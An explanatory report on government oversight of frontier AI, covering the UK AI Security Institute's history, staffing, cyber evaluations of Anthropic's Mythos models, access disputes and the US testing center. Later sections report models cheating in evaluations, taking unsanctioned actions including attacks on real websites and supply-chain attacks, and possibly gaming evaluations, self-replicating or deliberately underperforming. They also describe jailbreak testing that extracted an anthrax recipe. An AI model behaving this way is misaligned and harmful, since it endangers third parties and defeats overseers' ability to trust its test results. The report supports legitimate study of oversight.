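# State technical capacity and licensing for frontier AI

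## Why governments struggle to oversee frontier AI, and three proposed remedies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models. General-purpose means that one system can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Because models keep improving, one that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary in 2026. OpenAI builds the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic builds Claude, and Google DeepMind builds Gemini. Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. Governments buy these systems and seek to regulate them but rarely build them. Since 2021, researchers, company heads and legislators have argued over how governments can oversee the technology.

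To make such a model, a developer first trains a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, by feeding it text and other data and gradually adjusting the numbers until the network predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A large run occupies thousands of specialized chips for months. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that his company of about 40 people was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and expected to have 22,000 by December.

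The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff or contractors give it tasks to learn whether it could, for example, break into a network or guide someone through making a pathogen, and they try to trick it past its refusals. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Most developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, so they can still change or withdraw them. Others publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and nobody can recall it.

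### What the developer has and the government lacks

An official who wants to know whether a new model is safe to release must rely largely on its developer, which keeps the weights on its own servers and chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results. Most of the people who best understand those tests work for the developer or one of its rivals, and the same few companies control much of the hardware that could be used to repeat them.

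*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that if governments have no view into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official had heard of it. It proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Developers may not publish even basic facts about their models. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 took about five times the training compute of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI published no figure when it launched GPT-4. He urged Google DeepMind to declare the amount for Gemini.

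Suleyman's own attempt at outside oversight illustrates how little a watchdog can do when it relies on a company for information. Google appointed an ethics board of nine independent members, who had no legal power to block a technology. By Suleyman's account, they depended on what the company chose to show them. The board fell apart within a week in a dispute over one member's views, so the arrangement was never tested, but an official who has only a company's safety report to go on is in much the same position.

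Governments struggle to scrutinize even the AI systems they use themselves. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that outsiders have too little access to the AI tools used in diplomacy, which limits states' ability to scrutinize what they deploy. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), US agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI by spring 2026, but the firms they regulate have tools that the agencies cannot match. The same paper describes a similar imbalance that already exists in ordinary rulemaking. An advocacy campaign may send an agency a million form letters, but the agency's lawyers will concentrate on industry's detailed technical submissions, because those preview the arguments of a later lawsuit.

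Requiring companies to disclose everything would not be enough for governments to oversee frontier AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains why, using Collins and Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which lets a person talk credibly with specialists, and contributory expertise, which lets a person do the work. Regulators have relied on interactional expertise, which was enough where the only obstacle was a secret that the company could be made to share. It begins to fail when the system itself is hard to understand, and more so if a model can game its evaluations or conceal what it can do. A published test score is then of little use to officials who cannot tell whether the test worked.

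### Hiring, computing power and permission

The proposed remedies fall into three groups. First, a government can build state technical capacity, the ability to understand and test models without relying on the developer's claims, by employing its own AI specialists and giving them tools and access. Second, it can own computing power, pay for it and allocate it to researchers and its own agencies, or set the terms on which private owners use theirs. Third, it can require a license for frontier AI.

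People in this debate often use "license" to mean something weaker. Related instruments are listed below, each with an everyday example.

| Instrument | How it works | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License | An authority gives permission before the activity starts, attaches conditions and can withdraw the permission | A driver's license |
| Registration or notification | A person must tell the authority, but need not wait for its consent | Registering a birth |
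| Certification | A body attests that a product meets a standard; often, makers may sell without the mark | The Energy Star label on a refrigerator |
| Audit | An outsider examines records or a system and reports on them | An accountant's yearly check of a company's books |
| Voluntary agreement | The parties make a promise that no law obliges them to make | Shops in a town that agree to stop handing out plastic bags |

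Governments can combine these remedies. A license may require a yearly audit, for instance, and a voluntary promise can become a requirement. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Inflection, promised the White House that they would test models rigorously before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Fortune (2023) reported that Suleyman, who called Nvidia's chips a "chokepoint", suggested the United States make every buyer of them sign up to at least those commitments. The promise would then work much like a license, since a company that refused to sign would get no chips, and the government would be directing private computing power without owning any.

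### The 2021 case for measuring AI in-house

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for state capacity to monitor AI. They used examples from the time: the spread of facial recognition through firms such as Clearview AI, deepfake video, biased image and language systems, and recommendation engines that radicalize their users. In each case, they thought, companies had deployed a technology while governments lacked timely information about it. Governments routinely track inflation and road traffic, but for AI they only convened experts occasionally, which in their view was too slow.

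Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a task or whether it treats groups of people equally. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Their example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and two other firms performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred such systems, found large demographic disparities and published some 1,200 pages of further analysis. Both studies tested systems at a single point in time, but companies keep updating their products, so one that passes may fail a few months later. Whittlestone and Clark therefore wanted governments to run tests of this kind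 continuously.

The paper gives several reasons for the state to do this work itself rather than buy the results. Staff inside government can focus on questions that policymakers actually have, and they build skills that other departments can draw on. The government can also reuse the datasets and search tools for new purposes without depending on a contractor. Universities and firms could still do much of the work, provided that government set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure. The paper also contains an early version of an idea that later rules adopted. A language model's potential for benefit and harm grows with the computing power used to build it, so a government that knows where large amounts of compute are in use has early warning of who is about to build something powerful.

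Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was modest by later standards. It did not include licensing, and they say in a footnote that they do not want governments to have privileged access to companies' intellectual property, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer sees. That rules out most pre-deployment evaluation, which requires access to the model before customers have it. The testing institutes that Britain and the United States set up from late 2023 sought this early access. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a measurement body could end up with no connection to the people who make decisions, and they advised starting with small pilots that met a clear policy need.

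They ended by predicting that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring, private money would fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests, and deployments would surprise policymakers into hurried, uninformed lawmaking. The last prediction has some support. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules or protocol. But this was an executive order to one company, not a law, and the United States had a testing center by then, so the case is not a clean test of what happens when governments do nothing.

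### What "The Coming Wave" asks of governments

Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, goes much further. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and worked at Google after it bought the company. He has headed Microsoft's AI division since 2024 (The National, 2025); Microsoft had published its own licensing blueprint the year before he arrived. The book's theme is containment, which Suleyman (2023) defines in an excerpt, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, as an "interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" for keeping technology under control. The book ends with ten steps toward containment, the sixth of which concerns government.

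He wants democratic governments to return to "building real technology, setting standards, and nurturing in-house capability" (quoted from the book in *AI’s Wave*, a 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology). He argues that a state can steer AI better if it helps create it. Similarly, he thinks critics of the industry have to become practitioners to be credible. In-house staff would also record the harms that technology causes so that governments could learn from them. Developers of the most advanced systems would need a license, with requirements that grow stricter as capabilities rise. Beyond oversight, the chapter proposes heavier taxes on capital, including a tax on automation, and a large retraining program.

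Mustafa Suleyman models his proposed license on aviation. He told Axios in 2023 that aircraft are "unbelievably safe" thanks to "an extremely strict licensing regime" (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*). The comparison was still in use in July 2026, when Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

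Suleyman was less definite about timing. In the 2023 Axios interview he saw no real harm in AI at that stage, though he preferred acting too early to acting late, and said companies would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day. He told 80,000 Hours the same month that Inflection alone would be training models that large within 18 months, which would put that point in early 2025. Asked in that interview which commitments should become law, he named audits of model size, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching in bioweapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering, all of which governments could require without licensing companies.

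Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, the reviewers in Issues in Science and Technology, found many of the ten steps naive but thought the ones on government and treaties less far-fetched, since European and American legislators were already moving that way. The demand that states build technology is the weakest if it means building frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, argues that frontier-scale training is neither feasible nor necessary for most countries, which instead need enough domestic computing power for critical functions. The demand makes more sense if it means building what oversight requires: test suites, secure machines to run them on, and staff who have trained models themselves.

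When Suleyman argued for limits on publishing the weights of future models, he conceded to 80,000 Hours that he had a conflict of interest because he had raised large sums to build such models. He had the same conflict over licenses, which cost an established company less than they cost a newcomer.

### Why the remedies need one another

A developer applying for a license to release a model might submit a report concluding that the model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The official reviewing it has to decide whether the testers tried hard enough, because a model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with better prompting, extra tools or a little more training. To find out, the official needs colleagues who have run such tests, deep access to the model, and chips to run it on. Without these, an authority can only approve whatever is submitted or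 refuse on suspicion, without assessing the model itself.

Specialists without legal power may find a serious weakness but can only report it, and a developer that dislikes the attention can stop sharing its models. Public computing power may be a good research subsidy, but it does not help governments oversee developers unless someone can design evaluations to run on it.

A licensing authority also has to find developers who never apply. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compares the problem to radio, where the US communications regulator licenses use of the airwaves but people without a license can still use them with readily available equipment. An AI licensing authority would face the same evasion and would need staff who could detect large undeclared training runs.

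Finding these people is also difficult. Suleyman doubted that university researchers could do the job, because a doctoral student with access to one company's models may soon take a job at a competitor. He preferred professional security testers with clearances, whose business depends on keeping secrets and who could still say publicly whether a company met a standard. Government employees can also leave for industry.

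Even a well-staffed authority would have to work with unfinished methods. Research on how AI might cause catastrophe is young, and benchmarks often miss important capabilities, as *The Closing Window* acknowledges while calling on governments to use them. The tests that a license would depend on still need to be invented, which is a reason to hire staff before legislating and to doubt any license whose conditions assume that the tests already work. Britain started by hiring people for an institute, founded in November 2023, that had no licensing power.

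## How the UK built a government AI testing institute

The UK's AI testing institute grew out of a body with a broader job. In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce (foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT). The taskforce was meant to accelerate the country's own capability in such models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, and the money came on top of £900 million for computing power. When ministers later chose the tech investor Ian Hogarth as chair, they gave safety research the most prominence. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the taskforce the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

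The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even the company heads. In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the institute after four months of building a team, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Carter wrote in *UK Launches "World's First" AI Safety Institute* that the staff would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

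Ministers justified the institute by pointing to the surprise of ChatGPT's release, which they called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). At the launch they also promised that developers would no longer mark their own homework on safety, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records, and Sunak was still using the phrase in 2026. But the institute had no power to require companies to submit models or to fail the models it tested. It could examine only what companies agreed to show. By February 2024, three months after its founding, it had begun testing models before release, which is more than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for in 2021.

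### Recruits, pay and money

The institute grew quickly at first. The AI Security Institute reported in February 2024 that 23 researchers had joined since October, and that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Its *Fourth progress report* said that by May the technical team had passed 30 and the institute had announced a San Francisco office, presumably to hire people who already live near the laboratories. DSIT (2026) counted over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026.

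| Year | Technical staff | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Recruitment begins | £100 million to start the taskforce |
| 2024 | 23 recruits since October 2023 by February, more than 30 researchers by May | — |
| 2025 | — | £240 million allotted |
| 2026 | More than 100 | £66 million per financial year |

The 2025 figure comes from Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the institute's dispute with Washington, and the 2026 figure from the AI Security Institute itself. The two allocations total £340 million, but The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. £66 million is roughly $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, while the US center received about $10 million in 2026. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers and awards more than £15 million in research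 grants.

The institute pays researchers outside the civil service's normal scales. Its job adverts, reposted by Jobs Radar, put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000), made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". The government adds a pension contribution worth 28.97% of the base. According to the adverts, the role falls outside the government's pay framework for digital and data staff because it requires expertise in frontier AI safety. The institute can therefore outbid other departments for specialists, but its pay is far below what the laboratories offer. Many of its staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times.

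Some staff call their time there a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and the newspaper reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a return of around 200-fold, before dilution. He called the choice "expensive". Recruiting this way depends on people who can afford to be underpaid, or who care enough to accept it for a few years. That is workable for an organization of 100, but it is much less clear that it would work for a regulator that needs several hundred people.

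The adverts also allow secondments, in which another employer lends a person for a period. The published headcounts are totals, so they don't show how many staff are on loan or how many have left. Turnover is visible only among senior leaders. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote as director that he had joined a few months earlier, after a career that included running AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By May 2026 his title was interim director, and by September Henry de Zoete held the post. The technical leadership has been steadier. Jade Leung, formerly head of governance at OpenAI, has been chief technology officer since May 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist by October 2024.

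### From "safety" to "security"

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime, and that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nonetheless said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

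Both statements are roughly true. The institute's own list of posts goes back to February 2024 and, judging by the titles and summaries, includes no study of bias against groups of people in the year before the renaming either. The first round of published tests, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act autonomously, and safeguards. The renaming removed from the remit a topic on which the institute had published little or nothing. It also ended any prospect that the institute would repeat the 2018 and 2019 face-recognition tests on newer systems, the sort of work Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

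The institute continued its research on losing control of AI under its new name. In a letter to Parliament about the change, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Since then the institute has published a benchmark for whether a model can copy itself to other machines, tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and a comparison of ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, from a fund that it and its partners had increased to £27 million. It also continued its work on political persuasion, despite the line about freedom of speech. Its study of how chatbots change people's minds appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

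The same announcement included a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was therefore seeking an economic partnership with a company whose models its staff were testing for weaknesses, and it had no legal claim on those models if the relationship soured.

A second reorganization followed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko warned in the House of Lords that a replacement department would take 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. He asked for reassurance that the AI Security Institute would keep its momentum. The institute did not have to wait for the new department because it moved to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government.

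### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. Its evaluation is worth following because the institute published most of the numbers.

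The institute first needs access to the models, which it gets through voluntary standing agreements with the major developers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives the terms for an earlier Anthropic model. AISI received an early snapshot, a version of the model saved before Anthropic had finished it. Testers reached it through the programming interface that business customers use, with a setting that stopped Anthropic from storing their prompts or the model's answers. The setting protects the tests, because a developer that kept the prompts could train the next version to do well on them. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the institute had deeper access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, for which it got "helpful-only" variants that do not refuse requests. With those, testers can distinguish what a model cannot do from what it refuses to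 do.

Accounts differ on how much further the access extends. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches". The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if "approaches" means safety methods and not training methods, but then the institute would be testing finished models with little knowledge of what went into them.

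The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. The first is the capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in which a hacker breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The institute sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert, and averages five runs per model. Each run is limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers meter AI use) at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones. No model could complete expert tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them.

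Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps, so the institute built a simulated company network, or "cyber range", called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

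Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are treated as independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps completed is a more reliable measure because it reflects how far the model got in every attempt. The results also depend on the token budget. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the institute expected that an attacker with a larger budget would do better. The range was also easier to attack than many real networks, because it had no defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, "Cooling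 Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

The institute published these results six days after Anthropic's announcement. The post gives no start date, but ministers later told the Lords that AISI had the model before release, so the work took longer than six days. Tests of safeguards can be much quicker. Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. For weapons questions, the team uses an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until one gets past its safeguards. The New York Times watched it extract a recipe for anthrax from a system that had refused at first.

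The institute then reports its findings to the company, which decides what to do about them. The Future of Life Institute documents a case in which outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce those findings and compared them with its own results, for both the early snapshots and the final version of the model.

The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies. Its Mythos post ended by advising organizations to install updates, control access and keep logs. Within days, ministers used the results in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, adding the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 previously. The institute's first general public account, the Frontier AI Trends Report, came out in December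 2025, after two years of testing.

The Mythos figures were also soon out of date. A month later, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but luck is a harder explanation to accept for "Cooling Tower", which had stopped every earlier model.

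### When the test itself goes wrong

By July 2026 the institute had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the institute counts a model as cheating when it pursues something outside the task or forbidden by the task's rules. Cheating makes scores unreliable, and a model with hacking tools can also cause harm. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. According to Reporter.gr, the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their actions included attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code.

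In October the institute described changes to its security and the work that remained. It then published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people install and trust). The institute deserves credit for these disclosures. But the incident weakens a common assumption behind state testing, that moving dangerous tests from a company into government makes them safer. The government testers had the same containment problem as the companies, which disclosed similar escapes that summer.

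### What developers did with the findings

The institute's findings have led to changes in safeguards. The institute and its US counterpart repeatedly attacked the filters that Anthropic runs on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and found problems including "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the protections across many kinds of question. According to Burges Salmon's summary of the companies' own accounts, Anthropic then changed the architecture of the filters. Davies told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it had tested more than 30 by October 2025.

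None of these accounts describes a developer that postponed or cancelled a launch because of something AISI found. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgment, and AISI's figures came out afterwards. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On September 28, 2026, when the model was already out, it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Private warnings may have delayed a launch without outsiders knowing, but as far as the public can see, the institute improves safeguards on models that companies have already decided to release.

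### Access withdrawn and restored

In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The concern eased as the institute tested successive major releases, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, both jointly with the US center. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

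Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without showing it to the institute, the first time it had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that US organizations had received access. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic said no organization outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes his letter, which stressed that the institute was in "daily conversation" with the companies.

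A second setback came later that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes a senior official's reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier in the year, the US government had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

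On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that access had been restored. He said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

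The episode lasted about six weeks and is a fair test of voluntary access, with mixed results. Supporters can argue that goodwill got the institute things few laws would have specified, such as models with their refusals removed, and that diplomacy restored access faster than a court could have. But a foreign government suspended that access with a request, and British officials had no legal means of objecting.

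A British law requiring developers to submit models before offering them in the UK would have helped less than it seems. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not offered in the UK. It would have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies launched on September 22, but the companies would have had to choose between following British law and honoring a White House request, and they could easily have avoided that choice by delaying the British launch. The UK has slightly more leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

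The institute has a partial fallback that needs no one's consent, because anyone can download an open-weight model. In 2026 AISI estimated that the best recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By testing open models, the institute could therefore tell ministers roughly what closed models could do half a year earlier. That would help them plan defenses but not decide whether a new model should be released.

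### The bill that Labour promised

Labour came to power in 2024 promising to legislate on AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* summarized press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI testing institute into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. These changes would have fixed both of the testing institute's weaknesses, its lack of powers and its dependence on whichever department houses it.

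No such bill has appeared. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That is reasonable for a medical chatbot, which already has a regulator, but it does not cover a general-purpose model before anyone uses it. In August 2026, Narayan told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before deployment if it became the right tool, though he warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism" (ITPro, *Reports*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September that there was still no progress under Burnham.

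The most sweeping proposal before Parliament was a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced in September 2026. Drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, it would ban the development and operation of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to seriously damage British security because it can neutralize or circumvent the human authorities in charge. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs to such a system. The bill was due for its second reading on November 13, but backbench bills rarely become law without government backing, and according to a Mondaq article, this one was unlikely to get much further.

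In the October speech that restored testing, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses among the aims. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that even the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

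Byrne's committee went further in November. Its report found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and of power to halt an unsafe deployment. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the evidence, each applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to pause high-risk training, require independent verification, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

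One practical reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator is that companies might share less with a body that could block a product. They hand over snapshots and unguarded variants partly because the people who receive them cannot punish anyone. But a regulator that had not tested a model itself would have to rely on AISI's assessment, and AISI's dealings with Parliament suggest that it does not always respond quickly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left the committee's meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date in the conference recess, when members were away.

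## The US center for testing AI models and its three names

The United States announced its own testing institute, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) dates the launch to February 2024. The institute was placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement for more than 120 years and ran the 2019 face-recognition tests. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute, like the British one, had no power over the developers whose models it was going to test. Its first tasks were to develop test methods and testbeds for large language models and to look for ways of detecting AI-generated material.

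The Commerce Department created the institute without an act of Congress, as an office within NIST, an agency that already worked on measurement and standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the department did this "following" President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order gave departments instructions on AI, and the new office was meant to carry out some of them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This canceled the instructions but did not abolish the office or end its agreements with companies.

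The same arrangement left the institute vulnerable, because a commerce secretary can redesign or close an office that the department created on its own. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. He could have let it decline, but the new administration had uses for it, which probably helped. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that summer, assigned the center to work with leading American developers, and the center also began to examine Chinese models.

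### Agreements with five developers

The institute negotiated access to models company by company. On August 29, 2024, it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the companies' models safer. Such memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped sharing. Neither did that year, and the joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within four months.

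The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with three of the missing developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* confirms that these were the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

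By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, much as OpenAI did for the UK institute. Staff from other agencies could take part and gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the center convenes. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, which a purely civilian program would not need.

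The agreements did not increase public transparency. NIST said they were meant to share information, drive voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. The company and government officials could therefore learn of a weakness in the company's model, and the company could fix it, without customers knowing.

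### What changed in the mission

Lutnick changed the institute's job when he renamed it. The table compares NIST's August 2024 description of the institute with the mission it published in 2026 for the center, under its third name. That mission uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier texts used "AI".

| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The center, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial systems |
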